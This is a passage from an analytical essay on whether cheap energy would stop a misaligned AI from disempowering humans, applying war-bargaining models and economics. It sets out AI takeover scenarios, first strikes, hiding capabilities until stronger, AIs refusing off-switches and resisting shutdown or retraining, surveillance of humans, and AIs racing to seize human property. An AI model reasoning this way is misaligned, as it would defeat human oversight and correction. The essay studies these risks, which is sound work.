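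In the meantime, about 8.3 billion people living at Bangladesh's density, roughly 1,300 per square kilometer, would take up 6.4 million square kilometers, or 4.3 percent of all land (4.7 percent without Antarctica). This area already includes much of the farmland needed to feed them, since Bangladesh grows most of its own rice. But Bangladesh has exceptionally fertile soil, which often yields two or three crops a year, and it imports wheat, cooking oil and fuel. About 5 percent of the land is therefore close to a minimum for keeping everyone alive, and most people would be much poorer than they are now.

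An AI that ran on solar farms would lose about 5 percent of its possible power supply by leaving humans this much, and about a third by leaving them all their present farms and pasture. Even 5 percent is more than 100 million times Yudkowsky's half-billionth. Protecting the climate could require giving up even more. As calculated earlier, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat from non-solar power might eventually warm the Earth by nearly 2°C. An AI that could have used ten times as much, but stayed at that level for the sake of humans, would give up 90 percent of its possible power until it could move elsewhere.

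For a growing industry, a smaller share of the Earth mainly means a later start. If it gives up a share s of its capacity but keeps growing at the same yearly rate g, it reaches any given size later by

delay = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(1 + g).

The table shows the delay for each of these three shares.

| Share of capacity given up | Growing 30% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
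| 5% | 71 days | 27 days | 2 days |
| One third | 1.5 years | 7 months | 18 days |
| 90% | 8.8 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

These results help explain Christiano's guess of a one-month delay and the shorter delays he attributed to MIRI's view. But his guess leaves out the possibility that growth is slower or that humans keep more than a bare minimum, and in either case the delay could last years.

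Even then, a patient AI would permanently lose very little. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting reduces that distance by about one light-year. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the AI loses about 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the volume it could reach each year. It would therefore lose about 10⁻¹¹ of the total by waiting 27 days, and between one and two billionths by waiting 8.8 years.

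For an impatient AI that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a one-month delay means losing 0.8 percent of everything it hopes to gain, about 500 million times what a patient AI would lose. A slight fondness for humans would not outweigh that. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI also has less use for a takeover that takes years to bring benefits, and more reason to accept a deal with humans now. An AI racing against a rival might be unable to risk a month's delay, however patient it was.

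Greenblatt adds a more mundane risk, that the AI would care slightly about humans but never get around to helping them. People and companies constantly neglect things they would mildly like to do, even when these need few resources, because each one takes attention and has little to do with their other work. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at small tasks, but it would still have to turn to saving humans before the oceans warmed.

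### Staying alive and staying in charge

Most people would not choose the ways of sparing humans that use the fewest resources. According to Greenblatt, an AI with a very small motive to keep humans alive might let the oceans boil and put people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. This might take only a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Greenblatt explicitly says that humans would be disempowered in any takeover they survive, which includes all of these cases.

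Shulman's police illustrate the difference. Because they prevent people from doing anything the AI seriously objects to, the AI gives up little by letting humans survive. Soares agreed that "extinction" would be the wrong word if humans ended up confined to the solar system with primitive technology, though he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman replied that the AI would also give up little by sparing humans those limits. Survivors might then live well and travel widely, but only as long as the AI allowed it.

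If an AI leaves humans in power, rather than just keeping them alive, they might act against it, for example by switching it off or taking back resources it wants. If the chance of that is p, the AI's expected loss is roughly p times everything it would otherwise have. A one-in-a-million chance would mean an expected loss of a millionth of its resources, a thousand times more than using a billionth to keep people and their planet alive. Abundance doesn't reduce this share, because the amount the AI could lose grows with its wealth. For the expected loss to be as small as a billionth, the AI would have to be 99.9999999 percent sure that humans would never stop it.

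## Humans as a threat to an AI that lacks nothing

An AI that could lose everything if humans stopped it has a *security motive*, a reason to weaken others because of what they might do, regardless of what they own. Hobbes called this motive "diffidence". It challenges the third premise of the abundance argument, that scarce resources are the only motive for disempowering humans, because an AI can have all the energy it will ever use and still expect someone to switch it off. Defending the premise would require showing either that humans pose little danger to such an AI or that it has a better way to deal with the danger than disempowering them.

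### What humans could do

Humans could shut an AI down, retrain it, seize its property or build a rival. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why the owners of a misaligned AI would probably want to shut it down or retrain it. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI has no time or money of its own for its other aims, because the company owns both. If it resisted, the police, the courts and probably the government would take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown, while everyone who might help the company, possibly all of humanity, shares the risk that the AI retaliates. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would achieve little, since it already expects to be shut down.

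Cheap hardware lets an AI keep more backup copies and gives the owner less reason to delete an old model, since a few spare chips could keep it running. But as Salib and Goldstein note, a company forbidden to delete a model could still give nearly all its computers to a successor. For an AI with large ambitions, that would be little better than deletion. Cheaper compute also makes retraining easier.

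Abundance gives people less reason to seize any single thing an AI owns, since they could buy the same thing for almost nothing, but it may make seizing everything AIs own more tempting. If AIs owned most of the world's capital and had no votes, a government could fund itself entirely by taxing them.

Abundance makes compute cheap, which makes it much easier to build a rival to an advanced AI. Suppose that training a rival costs $10 billion, and that this cost falls tenfold every year. Only a few companies and governments could afford it at first, but three years later it would cost $10 million, which thousands of companies, universities and rich individuals could pay. The original AI would have improved in the meantime, but even a weaker rival could help humans find and disable it.

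### A bargain that both sides prefer to war

These dangers do not by themselves make a fight worthwhile, because fighting is also dangerous and destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states do not agree on the likely result of a war in advance and avoid the losses of fighting it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs of roughly human-level power.

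Let the two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins the whole pot with probability p and humans win it with probability 1 − p, but the war destroys a share d of it. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. If x is the AI's share under a peaceful deal, both sides prefer the deal to war whenever

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

In one of Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the pot. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is always d wide, where d is the share that war would destroy, because the two sides save that share by not fighting.

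Now make the pot 1,000 times larger. The effect depends on whether the damage grows with it.

| Damage from war | AI's share in acceptable deals, $100 pot | AI's share in acceptable deals, $100,000 pot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the pot | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| $20 | 40% to 60% | 49.99% to 50.01% |

If war destroys a fixed share, abundance leaves the range exactly as it was. If war has a fixed cost, abundance nearly closes it.

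For humans, the first row is usually more realistic, because a richer world has more cities and factories to lose. The second row better describes a patient AI that plans to settle distant galaxies. As calculated earlier, such an AI loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume it could reach for each year of delay, so a war that set it back 50 years would put only about a hundred-millionth of that volume out of reach.

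Fearon points out that the costs of war in the model are relative to the stakes. If two states have little to gain by beating each other, even a minor war has high costs in this sense. Defenders of the abundance argument can use this point to argue that an AI would have almost no reason to fight if it could win only farms and power stations and already had plenty of its own. But for an AI worried about its security, the stakes include everything that humans might one day take from it or stop it from doing, and those stakes grow with its wealth.

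A narrow range still contains a deal, but a small disagreement about who would win can rule it out. If each side estimates its own chance of winning, an acceptable deal exists only if

AI's estimate + humans' estimate < 1 / (1 − d).

The two estimates can add up to almost 125 percent when war destroys 20 percent of the pot, but they have to add up to less than about 100.02 percent when it destroys $20 out of $100,000.

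Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree by much more than that. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of winning a war, humans and AIs have never fought one, and biological weapons may not harm machines. Many people might also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

Fearon explains why the two sides often can't settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. Each side gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so the other has little reason to believe its claims. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Suppose an AI could win because it knew of a flaw in the software that runs the power grid. If it demonstrated the flaw, humans would believe it and then fix the software.

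Goldstein does not apply the model to AIs vastly stronger than humans, which would lose almost nothing in a fight, but the formula can be applied to an AI approaching that strength. If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning and war destroys 1 percent of the pot, both sides prefer a deal to war only if humans get between 1 and 2 percent. People might live very well on 2 percent in a rich enough world. However, a much stronger party would set the terms, and the model doesn't cover whether people would still make the important decisions.

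### When one side is getting stronger

Even if both sides know exactly how strong each is, they may fight because one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. The AI would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first round and, because it will have improved, a 0.9 chance in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first round takes both pots, minus the 5 percent of each that the war destroys.

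If humans fight in the first round, they can expect

0.7 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.33.

If humans keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole first pot, worth 1. In the second round, the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from a war, so it will accept no less, which leaves humans at most 0.145. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.145 to humans, and they do better by striking first.

The AI would much rather avoid this war, which is worth only 0.57 to it. It could offer humans the whole of the first pot and just over a third of the second, which is slightly more than they expect from fighting. That would leave the AI with about 0.66, so both sides would gain. But in the second round, the AI could demand 0.855 by threatening war, and nobody could hold it to its promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a deal to a fight but cannot trust each other to keep it.

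An AI that foresees the attack also has reason to strike first if surprise would help it. If surprise raised its chance of winning in the first round from 0.3 to 0.4, attacking would be worth 0.76 to it rather than 0.57. It might do even better by hiding its abilities until the second round. But an AI that seemed weak would reassure humans less if they knew that AIs had reason to hide their strength.

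Making both pots 1,000 times larger turns 1.33 into 1,330 and 1.145 into 1,145, so humans still have reason to attack. At any level of wealth, humans would keep the peace if war destroyed more than about 13 percent of the pot, or if the AI's chance of winning in the second round were below about 0.7.

But the pots need not grow by the same factor. If abundance is still on its way, the second pot might be ten times as large as the first, which would make it matter more who will be strong enough to claim it. Humans could then expect about 7.3 from fighting now and at most 2.45 from peace, and they would have reason to fight even if war destroyed a third of everything.

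Fearon's own version of the model has no last round. If the AI's chance of winning rises once, from p₁ to p₂, and then stays there, humans attack when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here δ is the weight each side gives to the next period compared with the present one, and c is the damage war would do to humans, divided by what is at stake in one period. The formula holds as long as war is not so damaging that humans would give up everything to avoid it. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the AI's chance of winning a war rises only from 0.30 to 0.35. The left side is then 0.015. If the damage to humans is twice what is at stake in one period, the right side is 0.02, and humans keep the peace. If abundance then makes the amount at stake 1,000 times larger and nothing else changes, including the damage from war, the right side falls to 0.00002, and humans attack.

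In Fearon's analysis, the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it never expects the other side to attack. For humans facing an improving AI, those terms could mean a comfortable life in which they no longer decide anything important.

Powell (2006), a political scientist, argues that bargaining is especially likely to break down when power shifts are large and rapid. AI could cause such shifts, because its abilities tend to grow with training compute and Goldstein expects some to appear suddenly. If AIs help improve AIs, their power could grow even faster. Cheap compute would let developers train larger models sooner, so abundance could shorten the time humans and AIs have to reach an agreement.

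Fearon notes that the stronger side can sometimes reassure the weaker one by giving up some of its future strength. In the two-round example, a reliable limit that kept the AI's chance of winning below 0.7 would be enough. Goldstein similarly recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities. But a bargain over whether an AI may improve itself, or whether humans may keep a working off-switch, changes each side's chance of winning a war. An AI that accepts an off-switch today will be in a weaker position when humans next want something from it, so it has reason to refuse even if the other terms are generous.

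### The case for law and trade

Matthew Barnett, who stressed the drawbacks of takeover in his reply to Carlsmith, argues that even a misaligned AI would usually do better under a system of law than by trying to overthrow it. An AI that could own property and sell its work could get rich and buy whatever it wanted, such as paperclips, and a very capable one would earn more. War would waste resources the AI could use for its own goals, and planning one would be dangerous because any ally it approached might report it.

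Barnett adds that because humans are weak, an AI might easily defeat them but would gain little security by doing so. He also does not expect one AI, or one united group of AIs, to become strong enough to rule everyone. Among many competing AIs, each would have reason to support laws that protect the weak, because newer models will one day overtake it too. He compares humans in such a world to retired people, who keep their savings even though younger people could easily overpower them.

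The comparison with retirees shows that people can keep their property without being able to defend it by force. But retirees also vote, have children in the workforce and are protected by laws that working people expect to rely on later. An AI will never become human, so it has less reason to care about rules that protect only humans, unless it sees them as part of a wider rule that protects it too.

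Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, has questioned how long an AI could safely wait. Humans currently hold most of the wealth and political power. With the help of capable AIs, they might quickly learn to build systems that reliably do what humans want, and a misaligned AI would then have no lasting advantage over them. A misaligned AI that gained a large lead might therefore expect to lose it, and decide to use that lead while it could.

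The AI is now the weakening side in the two-round example. If its chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1, it expects 1.33 from fighting at once and at most 1.145 from peace, the same figures that gave humans a reason to strike first. Cheap compute would also help developers train the AI's replacement sooner.

Finnveden also doubts that a peaceful transfer of power could happen quickly enough. If AIs came to own over 95 percent of capital within a few years but had no political rights, governments might take much of it away. Giving them political power to match their wealth would require major changes to democracy. Barnett accepts that such a sudden shift is a serious problem. But he rejects the assumption that misaligned AIs would act as a single group against humans, and thinks flexible institutions could give them less reason to revolt.

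They disagree mostly about timing and how unified AIs would be. Barnett's argument is strong if many AIs gain power gradually and each expects to need the law's protection, but much weaker if one AI has a short-lived lead and expects humans to replace it. Neither case depends on whether energy is cheap.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In the article on AI rights, Salib and Goldstein model what happens when the law gives an AI no protection. Humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. Attacks by AIs include anything that stops humans pursuing their own goals.

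| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, since 1,000 is more than 0 and 5,000 is more than 3,000. The same is true of humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs, so both sides still attack if abundance multiplies every payoff by 1,000.

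Giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed could change the payoffs. Suppose this right guarantees a submissive AI 1,500, even if humans exploit its work, and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI prefers to obey, because a fight would bring it only 1,000. But Salib and Goldstein show that this peace is fragile. If an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 to humans before the right was granted, instead of 5,000, they could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still have the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans give something up by keeping it and may regret it as AIs become more powerful.

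Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. A mutual promise never to attack would be worthless, because no court would remain to enforce it if an AI overthrew humanity. But courts can enforce smaller bargains. In one example, a company gives an AI some computing power to use as it likes, and the AI designs a vaccine in return. Each side gets something it values more than what it gives up. Many such trades could eventually make peace worth far more to each side than anything it could seize.

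Suppose trade adds 2,500 to what each side gets from peace. Peace is then worth 5,500 to each side, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner, which yields 5,000. But a side that expects to be attacked still prefers to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Both peace and war are now stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Fearon thinks states should easily solve a problem like this by talking to each other. Goldstein is less confident about humans and AIs, at least in keeping a war limited. Human enemies can often agree on limits without discussing them, because both sides have borders, cities and civilians they want to protect. An AI might have none of these, and its data centers might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some of the missing similarities, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica.

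Expecting to deal with each other for a long time would not be enough to keep humans and an AI at peace. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because he would be dead. Trade solves this problem only if each is worth more to the other alive than everything the survivor could take.

Abundance weakens this remedy. The AI in the vaccine example trades because humans own the computers it needs. An AI that already had plenty of computers would gain less from trade. If its gains fell from 2,500 to 1,500, peace would be worth 4,500 to it, and attacking a peaceful humanity for 5,000 would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could remain useful trading partners for longer than many people expect, but they accept that a very powerful AI might need nothing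 from humans. Cheap energy and compute therefore reduce an AI's reasons to rob humans and to keep them as partners, but not its reason to stop them from shutting it down.

Property rights would still help an AI with modest wants, because it could satisfy those wants legally and would have something to lose by rebelling. But the AI would have to trust humans to respect those rights, since any government able to protect its property could also take it.

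### Security by watching humans

An AI that did not trust humans could watch them and intervene only when they became dangerous. This would work if it could detect any serious threat early, stop the threat with little damage and expect to remain strong enough to keep doing so. It would have to be so much more powerful than humans that Goldstein's bargaining model would no longer apply.

Guarding humans forever could cost an AI more than fighting them once. Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list the costs of peace among four mechanisms that can lead fully rational actors to fight. Suppose guarding humans would take 5 percent of an AI's income every year, while defeating them would cost half a year's income. If the AI discounts the future at 5 percent a year, guarding them forever would cost a year's income in present value, so the AI would have reason to fight.

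Abundance does make humans safer in this case. Robot guards like Shulman's would take a large share of the resources of an AI confined to Earth, but almost none of the resources of an AI with a Dyson sphere. The richer AI would do better to watch people than to fight them if it had even a slight reason to keep them alive.

But abundance also gives the AI more to watch. If building a dangerous rival took a data center the size of a town, the AI could inspect a few hundred sites and leave everyone else alone. If a rival could run on a home computer, the AI would have to monitor ordinary homes. It might also have to control what people learned about AI, which chips they made and which machines they could repair without permission.

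Whether this would disempower humans depends on how much the AI forbids and whether humans can change the arrangement. Countries that let foreign inspectors count their uranium still govern themselves, and they can withdraw from the treaty. Humans might similarly agree to let an AI inspect their largest data centers in return for similar access to its own. If they could end the agreement, they would still control their own future.

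An AI worried about its security would have reason to stop humans from ending it, building a rival, disabling its sensors or electing a government that promised to do any of these. By Salib and Goldstein's definition, humans who placed an AI under total control would be attacking it, even if they never switched it off. An AI that took total control of humans would be attacking them in the same sense. People might keep their homes, money and most daily freedoms, but if they could never overrule the AI on anything that threatened it, they would have permanently lost control of their future.

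Barnett's point that weak humans pose little threat is a better argument that humans would survive than that they would keep power. The less able humans are to stop an AI, the less reason it has to act against them, but they also have less say over what it does. An AI that moved far from Earth and defended itself well might let people govern their own planet, but it would still have reason to stop them from building a machine that could attack it.

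## Rivalry between AIs and goods that cannot be made plentiful

An AI with plenty of energy and nothing to fear from humans may still compete with other AIs, and some of what they compete for would stay scarce even if materials became abundant. The value of a *positional good* comes from having more of it, or a higher rank, than others, so nobody can make it plentiful for everyone. For example, doubling every AI's compute would let each do twice as much work but wouldn't change which one has the most.

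### What stays scarce

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term *positional good* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Most goods are scarce only temporarily. Memory chips were in short supply in 2026, for example, but more factories can end the shortage. Hirsch was interested in goods that more production can't make plentiful, either because nature limits them, like seashore, or because they get worse as more people have them, like a quiet suburb. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly so. This group includes much more than rank. Someone who wants a house by the sea, for instance, may not care whether the neighbors have one too. Since most economists now use "positional" for goods that people judge by comparison, Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's wider group *fixed-supply goods*.

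AIs could want both kinds of goods. The largest share of compute is a positional good, and the AI that has it can probably out-plan the others. Only one AI or group can have the final say over the rules everyone follows, or be the first to claim new territory. Forethought's interview podcast lists scarce orbital slots among the advantages of industrializing the solar system early. There is also only one Earth, and an AI whose goal concerned this planet in particular, as in one of Christiano's examples, would not accept Mars instead.

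Humans currently own nearly all the compute, live on the Earth and have the final say over its laws. An AI that wanted a lasting final say for itself would have to disempower humans to get it, however much energy it had.

Cheap energy doesn't determine who gets goods that cannot be made plentiful. Suppose two AIs bid for the best orbit around the Sun, one with $60 million to spend and the other with $40 million. The richer AI wins by paying just over $40 million. If both become a thousand times richer, the same AI wins and pays just over $40 billion. Hirsch thought that growth would sharpen such competition, because people with enough food and clothing start to want leadership jobs and land in attractive places. He argues in the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of growth can satisfy these desires. Abundance might similarly leave AIs wanting mainly the things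 that nobody can make more of.

### Why a rival makes human property worth taking

AIs could also fight over human property that none of them wants for its own sake. A single dominant AI has little reason to take it, since doing so would speed up its expansion by only days or weeks. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that a few days can matter much more to one of several competing AIs. Gaining a few days adds almost nothing to the total the AIs eventually get, but it can change which of them gets the larger share. If industry doubles every month, an AI three days ahead of its rival has 7 percent more industry at any given moment.

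Suppose two AIs have 100 units of industry each and humans have 20. Industry doubles every year, and the AIs will eventually divide all the space they can reach. The table compares what an AI would gain by taking everything humans own, including when one AI has all 200 units and no rival.

| Situation | Gain, as a share of all reachable space |
|---|---|
| One AI, which expands 50 days sooner | 0.0000000025% |
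| Two AIs that divide space in proportion to their industry | 4.5% |
| Two AIs, with everything going to the larger | 50% |

Now suppose that each AI likes having humans around and would give up 2 percent of reachable space to let them keep what they have. A single such AI would leave humans alone, because 2 percent is about 800 million times what it would gain by robbing them. If two such AIs divide space in proportion to their industry, the results are as follows, in percent of reachable space.

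| | B takes human assets | B leaves them alone |
|---|---|---|
| A takes human assets | 48 each | A 52.5, B 43.5 |
| A leaves them alone | A 43.5, B 52.5 | 50 each |

If both AIs take human assets, each gets half, so neither gains on the other, and each loses the 2 points that sparing humans was worth to it. But this is a prisoner's dilemma like Salib and Goldstein's, so each AI does better by taking the assets whatever the other does. Both end up with 48 points instead of the 50 they would have had if both had spared humans, and humans lose everything.

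A stronger preference for sparing humans would help, but only if the AIs trusted each other. If sparing humans were worth 10 points to each AI, neither would gain by robbing them first. But an AI that expected its rival to rob humans would still want to take part, because the humans would lose their property anyway. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warns that a small motive to keep humans alive may not be enough if several AIs are racing to build industry, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share by holding back.

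Abundance can reduce this danger. If each AI grew to 100,000 units while humans kept their 20, taking those 20 would raise an AI's share of space by only 0.005 percentage points, and even a mild preference for sparing humans would outweigh that gain. The exception is a race in which the larger AI gets everything. Taking the 20 units could then decide the outcome between two AIs of equal size, however large they were, but it would make no difference if one AI already led by more than 20. Human property is therefore most at risk when the leading AIs are nearly equal in size.

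### Whether the winner would take everything

A small lead in resources might grow. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* describes an economic argument that an actor who starts with more than half of all resources and does not trade would gain a growing share of world output.

In space, the advantage could be even greater. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups that want to settle as much of the universe as possible and know each other's plans. The group with more resources can send a faster probe to every target the other chooses. If one probe travels at 94.3 percent of the speed of light, a rival probe of the same mass with 10 percent more kinetic energy would reach a target a billion light-years away about 8 million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Sandberg assumes that the first to arrive keeps what it claims, because it could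 burn the resources rather than surrender them to an invader.

But dust and radiation may limit how fast any probe can safely travel. Once both sides can reach that speed, extra energy no longer gets a probe to its destination sooner. Sandberg also shows that leaving first can be a mistake, because over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. An AI that expected its probes to keep improving would do better to wait, and by the time it launched them, human assets might be tiny compared with its own.

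The race for distant galaxies thus gives AIs less reason to rob humans than a war between AIs that still share the Earth. In such a war, control of a power station could help an AI survive. An AI might even destroy a station it had no use for, to keep its rival from using it.

### Whether rules among AIs would protect humans

Competition can also protect humans. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* suggests that humans would be harder to disempower in a world full of very smart AIs, because many of those AIs would have a stake in preventing it. The two-AI example gives this view some support. If A took all the human assets, B's share of space would fall by 4.5 points, so B has a reason to stop A, but B could also do that by taking the assets itself.

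Rules would be more dependable than this balance of power. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether both follow the same law. Like Barnett, he compares humans to retirees, who mainly need the people around them to respect property. If robots applied the same law to humans as to each other, a modest "retirement income" would buy humans a comfortable place in a vast, rich universe. Abundance helps here, because even a tiny share of the wealth would be enough to live on. However, the humans in Hanson's scenario would watch the future in comfort without controlling it.

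*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, much as people don't think a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. It adds that two AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trust, whereas humans could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. *On Owning Galaxies* likewise argues that humans would not be parties to the AIs' agreements.

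The comparison with hens assumes that AIs could easily agree on whom to exclude. This could be difficult at first because their property would be mixed up with humans', since AIs would run in human-owned data centers and might hold shares in human companies. Barnett's point that AIs may want laws to protect the weak also counts against excluding humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* suggests that the disagreement depends on why majorities today mostly don't rob minorities, even though they could. If the reasons apply to agents or institutions in general, humans are probably safe, but if they depend on human traits such as empathy and conformity, AIs might not share them.

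### Agreements between AIs

The AIs in the example could avoid the outcome they both dislike if each promised to leave human assets alone as long as the other did, and each could be sure the other would keep its promise. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) examines how AIs might make such commitments.

In the model, two AIs called Alice and Bob dispute a resource. Each eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program can depend on the other AI's program. For example, Alice might commit to demanding everything if Alice can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half and fighting if they disagree. Bargaining begins once each AI knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If the demands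 are incompatible, such as when Alice insists on 50 percent and Bob on 70, each does what its program specifies for failed bargaining, which may mean war.

A binding agreement of this kind needs commitments that the AIs cannot break and that each AI can verify. DiGiovanni suggests that interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model, might make this verification possible.

The ability to make commitments can also cause conflict. An AI that commits early to a high demand may force its rival to accept less, so each is tempted to commit before knowing what the other has done. An AI can protect itself by not learning its rival's commitments until it has made its own, since the rival then gains nothing by committing first. But if both do this, they may commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni does not assume that AIs would predict each other well enough to avoid this. The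 model leaves out private information, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be. It also leaves out reputation, which could make agreement easier.

Positional goods, such as the final say over decisions, are harder to divide than energy because two AIs can't both have the final say. Fearon observed that states can often settle disputes over an indivisible prize by compensating the loser or taking turns. Abundance makes compensation less effective, since an AI with all the energy it can use has little reason to give up power in exchange for more energy. The AIs could still draw lots or build a joint successor to make the decisions.

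AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a deal of this sort. Two misaligned AIs take 50 and 25 percent of space, and an AI aligned with the United States gets the other 25 percent and the Earth. The three build a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Making enough chips for it takes about a year, and even then they are not entirely sure they have given it the right goals. In *AI 2027*, two AIs also make a deal that produces an AI called Consensus-1, but neither bargains on behalf of humans, and Consensus-1 kills the humans. Both stories are fiction, but they illustrate why it matters who takes part in the bargaining.

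AIs that could trust each other completely would no longer need to race for human property. They would treat humans much as a single AI would, weighing the tiny gain from taking that property against how much they cared about humans. In the example, they would spare humans, because each AI values sparing them at 2 points. If they cared nothing for humans, they could agree to take 10 units each.

### Whether AIs would care about rank

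AIs could become rivals even if they don't enjoy being ahead. Tyssedal credits Hirsch with the insight that people will compete wastefully for goods in fixed supply even if nobody cares about status. Rivalry could also arise through selection. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) argues that selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier of space behave, because those who spread fastest come to dominate the frontier. Sandberg points out that such selection takes many generations, and that probes able to cross huge distances in one journey would go through only a few.

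Humans often want rank for its own sake, which Hobbes called glory. AIs have no evolutionary history of competing for mates, but training could give them a similar desire. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) discusses how an AI might come to value frustrating others' wishes, and mentions excessive concern for status as a related risk. An AI might pick up spite by imitating humans, or from training that rewards it for beating other agents. Suppose one agent scores 10 and its rival 12, and the first can give up 1 point to lower the rival's score by 4. If developers keep whichever agent scores higher, the first agent benefits from sabotage because it then wins by 9 to 8. If they judge each agent by its own score, sabotage only lowers the first agent's result by a point.

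Many developers already train language models by comparing several answers to the same question and reinforcing the better ones. Comparison alone does not teach sabotage, because no answer can lower another's score. The risk is greater when AIs train in games against each other, and Macé and colleagues recommend replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. Their argument is conceptual and shows how a desire for rank could arise, but not how likely it is.

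More energy for everyone would not satisfy an AI that wanted rank for its own sake. The danger to humans would depend on whom it wanted to outrank. If it compared itself only with other AIs, as Schmidhuber's view of their interests suggests, human property would matter to it mainly as a way to outrank them. If it wanted to rank above humans, it might prefer to keep them alive, but it would not want them in charge.

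## What happens to humans when AI no longer needs them

According to the abundance argument's fourth premise, humans would stay in power if an AI wanted nothing they own, did not fear them and faced no rival. But such an AI would also gain nothing by trading with humans or protecting them, and people have much of their influence today because others need their work, taxes and cooperation.

### Hume on plenty and weakness

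The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, Section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that the rules of property would lapse in a world of plenty. He imagined that nature gave everyone more than they could want, without any work. Nobody would bother to divide things up, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. He pointed out that people already treat air this way, and that in some countries wells have owners but land does not, because land is plentiful and water is scarce.

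Hume's view supports the abundance argument as far as theft is concerned, but it also implies that nobody would keep up the rules against theft. If energy were cheap for a few decades and then ran short, humans would need property rights just after AIs had stopped upholding them. Hume also had in mind a much greater plenty than low prices. His example of the wells suggests that people make rules about whatever is still scarce, and the Earth's surface would be scarce even if sunlight were not.

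Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist or to make humans regret mistreating them. He thought humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" but not justice, and the creatures could not really own anything: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." If humans were the weak creatures, a kind AI might treat them well, but they would keep their homes and governments only as long as it allowed. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier notes that Hume restricts society to rough equals, whose interests help to determine its rules, so humans in this position would have to live by rules they had no part in making.

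An AI would have a reason to treat humans justly if they could still hurt it, but it would also have a security motive to weaken them. Humans who couldn't hurt it would depend on its kindness.

Hume's examples show how unreliable kindness can be. He wrote that Europeans imagined themselves so far above American Indians that they abandoned justice and "even" humanity toward them. He thought women had done better because, although men had the strength to deny them all rights, women could usually win a share of those rights through men's attachment to them. An AI indifferent to humans would have no such attachment.

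Hume also observed that the rules of justice spread as separate societies find it useful to deal with each other. If he was right, AIs might extend those rules to humans as long as humans had something to offer.

### What trade guarantees

A country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything. It only needs a *comparative advantage*, meaning that it gives up less of other goods than its partner does to make a particular product. In the essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

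| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
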